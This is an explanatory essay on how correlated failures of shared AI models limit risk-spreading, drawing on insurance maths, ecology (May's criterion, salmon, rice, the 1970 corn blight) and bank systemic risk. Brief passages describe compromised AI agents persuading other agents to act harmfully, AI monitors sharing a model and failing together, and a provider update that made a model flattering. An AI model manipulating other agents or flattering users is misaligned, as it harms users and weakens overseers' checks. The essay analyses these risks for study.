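Having many users spreads the risk when most of their failures are unrelated, like house fires in different towns. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes independent losses among the conditions that make a risk insurable, because the law of large numbers then keeps the average loss over many policies close to its expected value. The paper cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company. A mistake by an AI provider is harder to price because it creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many customers.

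Real failures are rarely either wholly unrelated or perfectly simultaneous. Some arithmetic shows how much protection is left in between.

### The part of the risk that never averages out

If 1,000 firms use AI and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in any year, the expected number of failures is 10 a year (1,000 × 0.01). The expected number is still 10 if the firms always fail together, because all 1,000 then fail in one year out of 100 on average. But failing together does change how far the number of failures in a typical year is from 10.

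Statisticians measure this spread with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, or with its square root, the standard deviation. Let N be the number of firms, σ² the variance of each firm's losses, and ρ the error correlation, which is how far two firms tend to fail on the same occasions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). The variance of the total loss has a contribution of σ² from each of the N firms. It also has a contribution of ρσ² from each firm's pairing with each of the others, and there are N(N − 1) of those:

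Variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

The average loss is the total divided by N, so its variance is the expression above divided by N²:

Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero as more firms join, but ρσ² stays the same because it does not contain N. If ρ is 0.1, a tenth of a single firm's variance remains however many firms join.

Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective number, the number of independent firms that would provide the same averaging benefit:

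Effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used this formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, to show that a panel of nine AI models was worth only about 2.2 independent judges on one language task.

For a failure that either happens or doesn't, σ² is the chance that it happens times the chance that it doesn't, here 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The results for the 1,000 firms are:

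| Correlation (ρ) | Expected failures a year | Standard deviation | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the thousand firms spread risk about as well as ten independent firms. Adding another thousand would raise this effective number only from 9.91 to 9.96.

A correlation of 0.1 is large for rare events. If one firm has failed this year, the chance that any other particular firm has failed too is about 11 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Even a correlation of 0.001 would cut the effective number to 500, because a thousand firms form nearly half a million pairs, whose small contributions add up.

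An individual firm could not tell from its own records whether it fails alone or with everyone else, because its chance of failure is 1 per cent in every row of the table.

### When the tail matters more than the average

If each firm's chance of failure stays at 1 per cent, sharing a model leaves the average loss unchanged but makes extreme years more likely. A shared model might also be more reliable than the models it replaces, which would lower the average. Whether the higher chance of extreme years matters depends on how total damage grows with the number of failures. If each failure costs £100,000, the average cost is £1 million a year in every row of the table, and a government that could easily pay for a bad year might not care which row applied.

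Whether firms fail together matters if damage grows faster than the number of failures. When one hospital loses its systems, ambulances can take patients to the next one, but not if every hospital in the region loses its systems at the same time. Suppose total damage grows with the square of the number of failures. The average damage is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean. That comes to about 110 units a year if the firms fail independently and 10,000 if they all fail together, which is about 90 times as much for the same average number of failures.

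Limited backup capacity has a similar effect. Suppose specialist contractors can rescue up to 30 of the 1,000 firms in a year. If firms fail independently, more than 30 will fail in the same year less than once in a million years, so practically every firm that fails gets help. If they all fail together, 970 get no help in the bad year, which works out to an average of 9.7 a year over the long run.

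Rare, extreme losses also matter more when the harm is irreversible. A firm can sometimes earn back a bad year's losses in good years, unless those losses bankrupt it. A hospital can write up its notes after an outage, but it cannot take back a wrong dose that a patient has already received.

Expected shortfall measures the tail directly by averaging the losses in the worst few per cent of outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent of years. For the 1,000 firms, it is about 17 failures if they fail independently and 200 if they all fail together. In the second case, all 1,000 fail in one year in 100, which is a fifth of the worst 5 per cent of years, and no firm fails in the other years.

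Expected shortfall also picks up differences that correlation misses. The correlation is about 0.1 in both of these cases:

| | Rare total failure | Frequent partial failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | All 1,000 firms fail one year in 1,000; about 9 fail in other years | About 109 firms fail one year in 11; none fail in other years |
| Expected failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Average in the worst 5% of years | About 35 | About 116 |
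| Average in the worst 0.1% of years | 1,000 | About 135 |

A regulator who looked at the worst 5 per cent of years would worry more about frequent partial failure than rare total failure, but one who looked at the worst 0.1 per cent would worry far more about rare total failure. The correlation between AI failures is therefore not enough to determine how bad the worst year could be.

### What a common shock adds to the tail

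The preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses expected shortfall to study large groups of AI agents built on the same foundation model. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but in the paper they do not speak for either institution.

In their basic model, each agent's loss has two parts. One comes from a common shock, such as a bad update to the shared model, which occurs with probability p and causes an average loss of M per agent. The other is specific to each agent. These individual losses have mean μ and finite variance, and are independent of one another and of the shock. The tail level τ sets which outcomes count as the worst, so τ = 0.95 means the worst 5 per cent. The theorem also requires the shock's probability to be no greater than that of the tail (p ≤ 1 − τ).

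As the number of agents grows, their individual losses average out to μ, but the common shock does not average out. If it strikes in 1 per cent of periods, all of those periods are among the worst 5 per cent and make up a fifth of them. More generally, the shock accounts for a share p/(1 − τ) of the tail, so the expected shortfall of the average loss approaches

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

The ordinary expected loss is only Mp + μ. The gap between the two is a minimum that adding more agents cannot lower.

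With p = 0.01, τ = 0.95 and M = 1, the common shock adds 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 to the expected shortfall but only 0.01 to the mean. For the 1,000 firms that all fail together, 0.2 is 200 firms. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, with p = 0.03 and μ = 0.15, the formula gives an expected shortfall of 0.75 and a mean of 0.18. In their simulation of up to 2,048 agents, the expected shortfall settled at 0.752.

The twentyfold difference between 0.2 and 0.01 comes from choosing the worst 5 per cent of years, and would be the same for any common shock rarer than one in 20. It is not evidence that such a shock is likely. Averaging over the worst 5 per cent can also hide real improvements. Suppose the 1,000 firms divide equally among four models that fail independently, and each failure takes down all 250 users. The average is still 200 failures, because all the years with a failure still fall within the worst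 5 per cent. But the average over the worst 1 per cent falls from 1,000 with one model to about 265 with four, so the worst years are much less severe.

A larger group can still spread some of the risk when its members share a model. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 against recoverable losses. In a group of 256 independent agents, the reserve fell to $153 per agent. When the 256 agents shared a base model, each needed $782, about five times as much as an independent agent in the group but still well below the reserve for a single agent.

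For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee's model includes the share of agents exposed to the common shock and the strength of any control that prevents the harmful action. Halving the exposed share halves the part of the tail that comes from the shock. Reviewing actions afterwards makes no difference, because they assume the review comes too late. Requiring a doctor to approve a prescription before the pharmacy dispenses it counts as prevention, but an audit at the end of the month does not. They acknowledge that the result weakens if reviewers can stop some of the actions in time.

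AI monitors can make correlated errors, just as the systems they check can. If a bank uses N monitors built on one model, and their errors have correlation r, Nagaraj and Lee show that the variance of their combined reading is σ²((1 − r)/N + r), where σ² is the variance of a single monitor's reading. As with the 1,000 firms, which follow the same formula, the variance can't fall below rσ², so beyond a certain point extra monitors add almost nothing.

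### When failures spread between users

The calculations so far do not depend on links between users, but AI agents increasingly use one another's output and share tools and passwords, so Nagaraj and Lee add contagion. In their model, c is the average number of other agents each agent is linked to, and q is the chance that a compromised agent passes the problem along any one link. The branching ratio, β = cq, is roughly how many other agents each compromised agent affects.

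If β is below 1, an outbreak dies out after reaching a few agents. If it is above 1, an outbreak may take off and reach a share S of the whole group, where S is the positive solution of

S = 1 − e<sup>−βS</sup>

For example, if each agent has eight links and a problem has a 10 per cent chance of crossing each one, β is 0.8 and outbreaks stay small. If the chance rises to 15 per cent, β is 1.2 and an outbreak that takes off reaches about 31 per cent of the agents. At β = 2, it reaches about 80 per cent.

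Sharing a model probably raises q, because a trick that fools one agent is likely to fool its neighbour too. Using different models can therefore slow contagion as well as limit common shocks. Dividing the agents into isolated groups also helps. With four groups and β = 2, an outbreak that starts in one group can reach only about 20 per cent of all agents, though an attacker who starts one in every group can still reach 80 per cent.

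Isolating the agents' software may not be enough if they can still send one another messages. A compromised agent might persuade another to do something harmful, without breaking into anything. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the technical links give a branching ratio of 0.8, which is safe on its own because it is below 1. Persuasion adds 0.4, taking the total to 1.2, which is high enough for a large outbreak. Adding the two assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the problem by both routes. If it can only pass on the message, neither route would cause a large outbreak in this example.

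Agents can also increase their losses by copying one another. Suppose each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average loss to its own. An initial loss of 1 then adds λ, then λ², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.5, the loss doubles. In a large group with no common shock, this raises the average loss but does not fatten the tail.

The result changes if agents copy one another more in bad times. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which λ rises from 0.1 in normal conditions to 0.6 under stress. The average loss then rises from 0.167 to 0.375, even though every agent uses a different model and there is no other common shock. If this happens in practice, using different models would not be enough to make failures independent.

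The idea that models copy one another more under stress is an untested conjecture, and the existing evidence on copying is mixed. In an experiment by Hansen and Lee, language models without special instructions followed the crowd in 0 to 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for human finance professionals. Models told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, although they still missed most of those opportunities.

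### When an attacker chooses the target

Having many users doesn't make a model more likely to fail by accident, but it may make an attack more likely, because the attacker can harm or rob more people at once. Nagaraj and Lee compare the gain from attacking a shared model with the gain from attacking a single user. The shared model is harder to break into and the risk of punishment is greater, but the gain grows with the number of users, so above some number the shared model becomes the better target. In their illustration, this number is 5 for an attacker who mainly wants to cause disruption and 36 for a criminal who worries about being caught.

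If attackers make more effort as the prize grows, the probability of a common shock rises with the number of users. Adding users then increases the expected shortfall per user, up to a limit, instead of reducing it as it would with independent failures.

This result depends on the assumption that the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the number of users but the cost of the attack does not. The assumption about cost is doubtful because a provider with more customers can spend more on security. Nagaraj and Lee agree that better defences make the shared model less attractive to attackers, so the outcome depends on whether security improves as fast as the value of the target grows.

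Past attacks may not be a good guide to this risk. Most attackers want money and choose easy targets, so the records contain many small incidents. The worst losses would probably come from a rare attacker trying to cause as much disruption as possible. A long history of minor attacks could therefore be consistent with a serious threat, although it does not show that one exists.

Nagaraj and Lee chose all their parameters for illustration and describe estimating real ones as an unsolved problem. Their theorems show what follows if a common shock exists, but not how likely one is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, uses the term accumulation risk for the possibility that one cause will produce losses for many policyholders at once. It judges this risk from AI to be low now, or manageable by excluding some losses from policies, but expects that to change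 quickly as businesses rely on fewer providers and give AI more important tasks.

### The conditions that diversification needs

A large number of users reliably spreads the risk of AI failures only under these conditions:

1. The correlation between failures must be low, and "low" becomes stricter as the number of users grows. With 1,000 firms, a correlation of 0.001 already halves the effective number. Buying from several vendors does not help if they share a model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a shared model that misjudges how a type of building is constructed, which could lead several insurers to underestimate their losses together.

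2. The correlation must stay low in bad times. In the example of rare total failure, the firms look independent in 999 years out of 1,000. Someone who studied them for a decade would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no sign of the shared weakness.

3. Individual losses must have finite variance, so that one enormous loss does not swamp the average. Pooling 1,000 independent losses normally cuts the standard deviation of the average by a factor of about 32. But if the chance of a loss greater than x falls only in proportion to 1/x<sup>1.5</sup>, the variance is infinite and pooling narrows the typical spread by a factor of only about 10. Nagaraj and Lee cite data on cyber losses that show heavy tails, although a heavy tail does not always mean infinite variance.

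4. No single user can account for too much of the total. When users differ in size, the 1/N in the variance formula becomes H, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of their shares. If one hospital group accounts for half of all possible losses, H is at least 0.25, so the effective number cannot exceed four even if everyone fails independently.

5. No adversary can be choosing the moment. Independent accidents rarely happen on the same day, but an attacker who has found a weakness in a shared model can save it and use it against every user at once, perhaps on a day when the main alternative is already down.

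## When does diversity keep an ecosystem stable?

Diversity keeps an ecosystem's total output steady when its species respond differently to the same drought, flood or disease, and helps much less when they share a weakness. Ecologists argued about this for half a century, partly because they meant different things by "stable". They have also tested the idea in fields and rivers for decades, whereas AI models are too new to have records that long.

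### Elton, May and the fragile community

The British ecologist Charles Elton argued in 1958 that communities with few species are easier to upset than rich ones. McCann (2000), who reviewed the dispute, explains that Elton relied on repeated observations that invading species mostly took hold on farmland, where people had removed most of the original plants, and that outbreaks of plant-eating insects were common in northern forests but unheard of in diverse tropical ones. These comparisons suggest that diversity helps, but tropical forests also have a different climate, which could explain why they had no outbreaks.

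Robert May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, put the question into mathematical form in 1972 and got the opposite answer. He imagined a community of S species in equilibrium, each of which would recover from a small disturbance if it lived alone. He then added interactions between them at random, some helpful and some harmful. C is the share of pairs that interact, and σ is the typical strength of an interaction, on a scale where each species' own rate of recovery is 1. When S is large, the community almost certainly returns to its equilibrium if

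σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly does not if σ√(SC) is above 1.

Each species is affected by about SC others. These effects are random, so they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only with the square root of SC. Once that strength exceeds the species' own rate of recovery, a small disturbance grows instead of dying away.

With 100 species and C = 0.1, √(SC) is 3.16, so the community is stable as long as σ is below 0.32. With 200 species and the same C, √(SC) is 4.47 and the limit falls to 0.22. A community with σ = 0.25 is therefore stable at the smaller size and unstable at the larger one:

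| Species (S) | Share of pairs that interact (C) | Links per species (SC) | σ√(SC) for σ = 0.25 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.79 | Stable |
| 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.12 | Unstable |
| 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.79 | Stable |

The last row has twice as many species as the first but is just as stable, because each species still has about ten links. In May's model, adding species reduces stability only if it raises the number of links per species.

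According to Akjouj et al. (2024), in *Complex systems in ecology*, May started from the observation that real ecosystems with many species seem to last. If a random community of that size would collapse, real ones cannot be random in the way he assumed. May himself showed that the arrangement of links between species matters. Almost none of his 12-species communities were stable when their links were placed at random, but 35 per cent were stable when the same number of links formed three separate blocks of four species. McCann describes later models in which adding species made a food web more stable, provided most interactions were weak. Allesina and Tang (2012) extended May's criterion from random interactions to particular types, such as those between predators and prey.

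### Why both sides could be right

Ecologists have used "stability" to mean different things. Elton was concerned with violent swings in population and with invasions. May asked whether every species would return to its old abundance after a small disturbance. Field ecologists usually measure how much the total biomass (the weight of living material) varies from year to year. Ives and Carpenter (2007) call the many definitions a fundamental problem for the debate.

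Suppose a meadow produces 70 kg of grass and 30 kg of clover in a wet year, and 30 kg of grass and 70 kg of clover in a dry one. The total yield is stable at 100 kg of hay every year, even though the yield of each plant changes by more than a factor of two between wet and dry years.

The same choice arises with AI. A government that wants hospitals to keep working should care about the total supply of AI services. It need not worry if individual providers grow or shrink, as long as hospitals can switch between them. An investor in one provider would care about how that provider does.

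### The portfolio and insurance effects

Diversity stabilizes an ecosystem partly through averaging, which also spreads risk among independent firms. Ecologists call this the portfolio effect. Doak, Bigger and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology* that this averaging nearly always makes the total across species vary less when there are more species, even if the species do not interact strongly.

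Tilman, Lehman and Bristow replied in the same year that averaging is not quite inevitable. It also depends on how the variance of a species grows with its abundance. Suppose k species share a total biomass M equally, their fluctuations are uncorrelated, and a species with biomass m has variance cm<sup>z</sup>, where c and z are constants. Then

Variance of the total = k × c(M/k)<sup>z</sup> = cM<sup>z</sup>k<sup>1−z</sup>

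If z = 1, k drops out and extra species make no difference, because one large population averages out the variation among its members as well as several small ones would. If z is above 1, the variance of the total falls as k rises. At z = 2, doubling the number of species halves the variance, just as doubling the number of firms does when pooling independent firms.

Yachi and Loreau proposed a second mechanism in 1999, the insurance effect. Species respond differently to the same conditions, so a community with many species is more likely to include some that do well in a drought and others that do well in a flood. Unlike the portfolio effect, which can arise from chance fluctuations alone, the insurance effect requires species to differ in how they react.

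Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, measure these differences with synchrony, which is how far the members of a system rise and fall together over time:

φ = variance of the total / (sum of the members' standard deviations)²

It runs from 0, when the fluctuations cancel completely as in the meadow, to 1, when all the species move in step. If S species are equally variable and their average correlation is ρ, this becomes

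φ = (1 + (S − 1)ρ)/S

Synchrony is exactly 1 divided by the effective number of species. Sixteen uncorrelated species have a synchrony of 0.06 and an effective number of 16. With an average correlation of 0.5, sixteen species have a synchrony of 0.53 and stabilize the total about as well as two independent species.

Loreau and de Mazancourt think that competition between species does not usually help to keep their total biomass steady. Many ecologists had believed that it does, because a species that declines leaves room for its rivals. In one of their simulations, two species that did not compete had a correlation of almost zero (0.02), and their total biomass typically varied by 2.8 per cent of its mean. With strong competition the correlation fell to −0.74, but the total varied by 4.3 per cent. Competition made the two species move in opposite directions, but it also made each swing more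 widely. They found exceptions, mainly where one species recovers much faster than the other.

How species respond to the weather seems to matter more. *Environmental responses, not species interactions, determine synchrony of dominant species* reached that conclusion from models of five dry grasslands. In a Chinese forest experiment with plots of 1 to 24 tree species, *Species richness stabilizes productivity via asynchrony and drought-tolerance diversity* found that plots with more species had steadier productivity, mainly because their trees had good and bad years at different times. Differences in how the trees coped with drought contributed to this.

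### Results from grassland, salmon and rice

The best controlled of the field studies comes from Minnesota. In *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) sowed 168 plots, each nine metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species drawn at random from a list of 18. They weeded the plots to keep the number of species roughly as planned, and cut and weighed samples every August from 1996 to 2005. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over the decade. They measured stability as average biomass divided by its standard deviation. The 16-species plots were about 70 per cent more stable than the one-species plots, although the individual species in them were less stable.

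Variance rose with abundance to the power z = 1.60, so the condition for the portfolio effect held. The 16-species plots also had 180 per cent more biomass than the single-species ones over the last five years, and a higher average raises the ratio too. But Tilman and colleagues found no sign that species' fluctuations offset one another more in the richer plots. With z = 1.60, sixteen equally abundant and uncorrelated species should be about 130 per cent more stable than one, even without the extra biomass. The gain in the real plots was much smaller, possibly because a few species supplied most of the biomass.

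They also discuss an earlier experiment in which other researchers imposed an eight-week drought and found that the share of biomass a plot lost did not depend on how many species it contained. Diversity may therefore steady an ecosystem through a decade of mixed weather but do little to protect it from one severe shock, which is the main worry for AI.

The salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska show that diversity within a single species can help keep its numbers stable. *Biocomplexity and fisheries sustainability* (Hilborn, Quinn and colleagues, 2003) describes several hundred separate spawning populations, with different life histories and adaptations to their own streams and lakes. *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* (Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues, 2010) estimates from five decades of data that if the salmon formed one uniform population, their yearly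 returns would vary 2.2 times as much and the fishery would have to close ten times as often.

Both comparisons depend on a model of a uniform population, because Bristol Bay could not be observed without its diversity. The several hundred populations reduced the standard deviation of returns 2.2-fold, only about as much as five equal, independent populations would (2.2² ≈ 4.8). Even so, this made poor years much rarer. If returns followed a bell curve and the fishery closed whenever they fell more than one standard deviation below average, it would close in 16 per cent of years. With the same threshold, making returns 2.2 times steadier would cut that to 1.4 per cent.

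Populations can lose this protection without disappearing, so counting them would not reveal the loss. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) found that more than 90 per cent of the Chinook salmon populations in the Snake River basin, in the north-western United States, became more synchronised over 40 years. Over the same period, people bred more salmon in hatcheries. The timing does not prove that hatcheries were the cause, but salmon populations in Bristol Bay, where people had interfered less, showed no such trend.

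Mixed planting of rice in Yunnan, China, is an example of diversity protecting against disease. Zhu and colleagues worked with farmers to plant mixed varieties in every rice field of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, with single-variety plots for comparison. They report in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000) that blast, a fungal disease, was 94 per cent less severe on susceptible varieties in the mixtures than on the same varieties grown alone, and that their yield was 89 per cent higher. The susceptible plants were a highly valued glutinous rice and their neighbours a resistant hybrid, according to Rice Today, the International Rice Research Institute's magazine.

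ECHO, an agricultural development organisation, notes that some of the combinations the researchers tried did not control blast. It adds that the taller glutinous plants may also have yielded more because they got better light. Farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the two years. They harvested by hand, so they could easily keep the two kinds of grain apart. According to Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Feet of clay* (2007), the area under mixtures grew from 3,300 hectares in 1999 to more than 200,000 in 2002, which suggests that farmers found the method worthwhile.

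### The corn blight of 1970

American farmers in 1970 could choose among many hybrids of corn (maize), but more than 85 per cent of what they planted had the same type of cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. To make hybrid seed, a company crosses two inbred lines and must stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which carry the male flowers. This cytoplasm carried a trait called Texas male sterility, which kept the mother plants from producing working pollen, so the tassels could stay on. Because corn inherits cytoplasm only from the mother, companies could use the same cytoplasm in very different hybrids.

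This cytoplasm also made plants susceptible to disease. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes an early trial in which two researchers planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for the Texas cytoplasm. The lines with it were susceptible, and those without it were resistant. Because nothing else differed, the researchers could identify the cytoplasm as the shared weakness, which they could not have done by comparing commercial hybrids.

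Southern corn leaf blight had been a minor disease in the United States. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* traces a new race of the fungus to the Philippines in 1961 and to the Midwest's Corn Belt in 1969. In the spring of 1970, Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, warned in writing that although the hybrids varied genetically, "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform" (quoted in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*). By then it was probably too late to produce different seed for that year.

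In 1970, southern corn leaf blight spread from Florida to Minnesota and destroyed about 15 per cent of the US corn crop, a loss of $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at 16 per cent, or about $8 billion in today's money. Bad weather does not explain the loss, because conditions that year were fine for growing corn, as Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) points out. It adds that the 1988 drought and the 1993 floods hurt the harvest more.

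The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H) shows how misleading the number of hybrids was as a measure of diversity. If one cytoplasm had at least 85 per cent of the crop, H was at least 0.72 (0.85²), equivalent to fewer than 1.4 equally common cytoplasms. But farmers lost less than a fifth of the susceptible crop, even if all the damage fell on plants with the Texas cytoplasm.

The epidemic lasted only one year. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* explains that seed companies turned to resistant stocks, which had to be detasselled by hand and produced slightly worse hybrids. They could switch because other cytoplasms still existed and people still knew how to detassel.

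People disagree about how much blame the seed companies deserve. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* treats the epidemic more as bad luck than as a grievous error. Pataky, in *The Corn Blight of 1970*, describes a series of technical changes that each solved a production problem but together left the crop almost uniformly susceptible. Both seem fair. It was bad luck that a fungus adapted to this cytoplasm rather than to a rarer trait, but the damage could spread across half a continent only because nearly everyone had planted corn with that cytoplasm.

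### How much of this carries over to AI?

The averaging formulas apply exactly to AI, because they describe variances regardless of what is being measured. For AI, the exponent z describes how the variance of losses grows with a provider's number of customers. If a provider's failure stops all its customers at once, the loss is proportional to the number of customers and the variance to the square of that number, so z is 2. Dividing the customers among independent providers then gives the full benefit of averaging. If customers fail separately for local reasons, such as a burst pipe, z is 1 and adding providers does not change the variance.

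We cannot work out from the formulas how differently AI models respond to the same stress. A deep-rooted plant and a shallow-rooted one cope differently with drought for physical reasons, but two AI models may share training data or a data centre, and so may fail together. Ten hospital note-taking products could, like the corn hybrids, differ in everything except the part that fails. The Wisconsin trial suggests testing this by changing only the model underneath a product and seeing which errors disappear.

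AI providers are also less able to take over from a failed competitor than plants in a meadow are. When one plant dies back, its neighbours can use the light and water it leaves without anyone arranging it. A hospital that loses its model needs a tested connection to another, and the other provider needs spare computing capacity. Suppose four providers each handle a quarter of all requests and run at 80 per cent of capacity. If one fails, the other three have room for three-quarters of its requests. At 90 per cent of capacity, they have room for only a third, and an overloaded provider may fail too. Even in ecology, there is only weak evidence that competing species stabilise total biomass by replacing one another.

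Market shares could mislead in the same way as the competing species in the simulation. When customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, one company's share falls as the other's rises, so the two shares are negatively correlated. That doesn't show that the companies' models would respond differently to the same attack.

A failure at an AI provider can also reach users much faster than a disease spreads through crops. The new blight reached the Corn Belt eight years after it was discovered in the Philippines, and seed companies had a winter to prepare after the bad harvest. OpenAI's flattering update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on the day the government's letter arrived. Mixed planting works largely by slowing a disease as it moves from plant to plant, so it is a poor model for a fault that reaches every user directly from the provider.

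It is a better analogy for AI agents that infect one another, because the branching ratio matters in both cases. If the ratio is 1.6 and half of each agent's contacts switch to a model that resists the problem, the ratio falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. As with the rice, the second model has to resist that particular problem, not merely be different.

The comparison is weakest on repair. In a wild population, plants that survive a disease leave more offspring, so resistance can spread without anyone understanding the disease, but many plants die first. A provider can correct a fault for every customer within hours of finding it, which no farmer can do with a crop already in the ground. But someone has to notice the fault, and the correction also changes every customer's model at once. The seed companies' recovery and OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o both depended on having an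 alternative in reserve.

May's criterion is general mathematics, but it covers only disturbances that grow as they pass between the members of a system. A hospital, a bank and a software firm with no links to one another have C = 0, so they meet the criterion, but a fault in a model they all use could still affect all three. The criterion becomes relevant when organisations that share a model also depend on one another, as banks do. Bank regulators later borrowed from ecology because of this interdependence.

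## Why can safe firms add up to a fragile financial system?

Every bank in a financial system can become safer while the chance that they all fail together rises. This happens when banks reduce their own risks in the same way, for example by holding the same mix of investments or measuring their losses with the same model. Economists worked out most of the reasoning before language models existed, and researchers have begun to test it on AI traders.

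### How diversification makes banks alike

The economist Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 that an investor's risk depends on how assets move together as well as on how risky each one is. Splitting money equally between two equally risky assets halves the variance if they are unrelated, but doesn't reduce it if they always move together. Averaging works the same way for firms' losses.

Markowitz was advising a single investor. His advice has a side effect when every bank follows it and ends up with the same portfolio. Imagine two banks and two assets. At the end of the year, each asset is worth between £0 and £100, with every value equally likely and independent of the other asset's value. Each bank can afford one whole asset, or parts of both that add up to one, and fails if its holdings are worth less than £10 at the end of the year.

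A bank with only one asset has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If two banks hold different assets, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). If each bank instead holds half of each asset, it fails when the two values add up to less than £20. On a square chart with one asset's value along each axis, those outcomes form a triangle with an area of 200 out of 10,000, or 2 per cent. Each bank is now a fifth as likely to fail, but because both banks hold the same assets, they always fail together, and the chance that both fail has doubled from 1 to 2 per cent.

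This is the two-bank case of a toy model in Haldane and May's *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, published in 2011. The banks could also choose something in between:

| Each bank's portfolio | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One asset, different for each bank | 10% | 1% |
| 80% in one asset and 20% in the other, with the second bank doing the reverse | 3.1% | 1.25% |
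| Half in each asset | 2% | 2% |

The best row depends on how much worse it is for both banks to fail at once. Suppose each failure costs £1 billion, and a joint failure costs an extra £10 billion because no healthy bank is left to take over the customers. The expected cost is then £300 million a year in the first row, £188 million in the second and £240 million in the third. The 80/20 portfolios have the lowest expected cost because they provide most of the safety of an equal split while keeping the two banks different.

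Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that this holds more generally. If a systemic crisis adds any cost beyond the individual failures, full diversification is no longer best for society, and the best degree of diversification may be very low. In the example, a small step away from the equal split barely changes each bank's own risk but immediately lowers the risk of a joint failure. Each bank wants the portfolio that is safest for itself, while the regulator wants the banks to differ. Beale and colleagues (2011) called this conflict "the Regulator's Dilemma" and suggested encouraging banks to diversify in different ways, as in the second row.

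In the example with five banks and five assets, full diversification cuts each bank's chance of failure from 10 per cent to 0.026 per cent. It also makes the collapse of all five banks 26 times as likely, but the chance of that is still only 0.026 per cent. Holding one asset each would be better only if the collapse of all five cost more than about 2,000 times as much as a single failure. Real assets tend to fall together in a crisis, so real banks gain less safety from diversifying than the banks in the example.

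### When pooling adds to the risk

Heavy-tailed losses can make pooling harmful even to the firms that do it. Suppose the chance that a firm loses more than x is proportional to 1/x<sup>α</sup>, so a smaller α means more frequent disasters. If N firms share their losses equally, each firm's share will usually exceed x only when one of them has lost more than Nx. Any of the N firms could be the one, so the chance is roughly proportional to

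N × 1/(Nx)<sup>α</sup> = N<sup>1−α</sup>/x<sup>α</sup>

When α is 2, pooling losses among four firms cuts each firm's chance of an extreme loss by three quarters. When α is 1, pooling makes no difference. When α is 0.5, pooling doubles the chance, because each firm now shares its partners' extreme losses, and a quarter of such a loss is still ruinous.

In *Diversification Disasters*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011) modeled financial firms with heavy-tailed losses and found that firms can share more risk than is good for society, depending on the shape of the loss distribution. A tail index (α) below 1 implies an infinite average loss, which no real firm can suffer, so that case is best read as a warning about losses large enough to exhaust a pool. For AI, the finding matters mainly to insurers, because two hospitals that use the same AI model don't share each other's losses unless they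 have agreed to.

### Banks as an ecosystem

Robert May, whose criterion of 1972 had unsettled ecologists, wrote his paper on banks with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England after the financial crisis of 2007–09. In the network model they discuss, a bank has loans to other banks and external assets such as mortgages, and it owes money to other banks and to depositors. Let θ be the share of its assets that it has lent to other banks, and γ its capital (assets minus debts) as a share of its assets. If a shock destroys a fraction f of its external assets, the bank fails when

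f(1 − θ) > γ

If a bank has a fifth of its assets in loans to other banks and a tenth of its other assets become worthless, it loses 8 per cent of its total assets. It survives this loss if its capital is 10 per cent of total assets, but fails if its capital is 5 per cent.

The failed bank's lenders then take losses. With more lenders, each loses less, so links between banks can dilute this kind of contagion. But Haldane and May thought two other kinds were more important in practice, and neither is diluted this way. In the first, failing banks sell assets in a hurry, which lowers the assets' value for every other bank that holds them, and the effect grows as more banks fail. In the second, banks that fear running out of cash call in their loans to other banks, which then do the same to their own borrowers.

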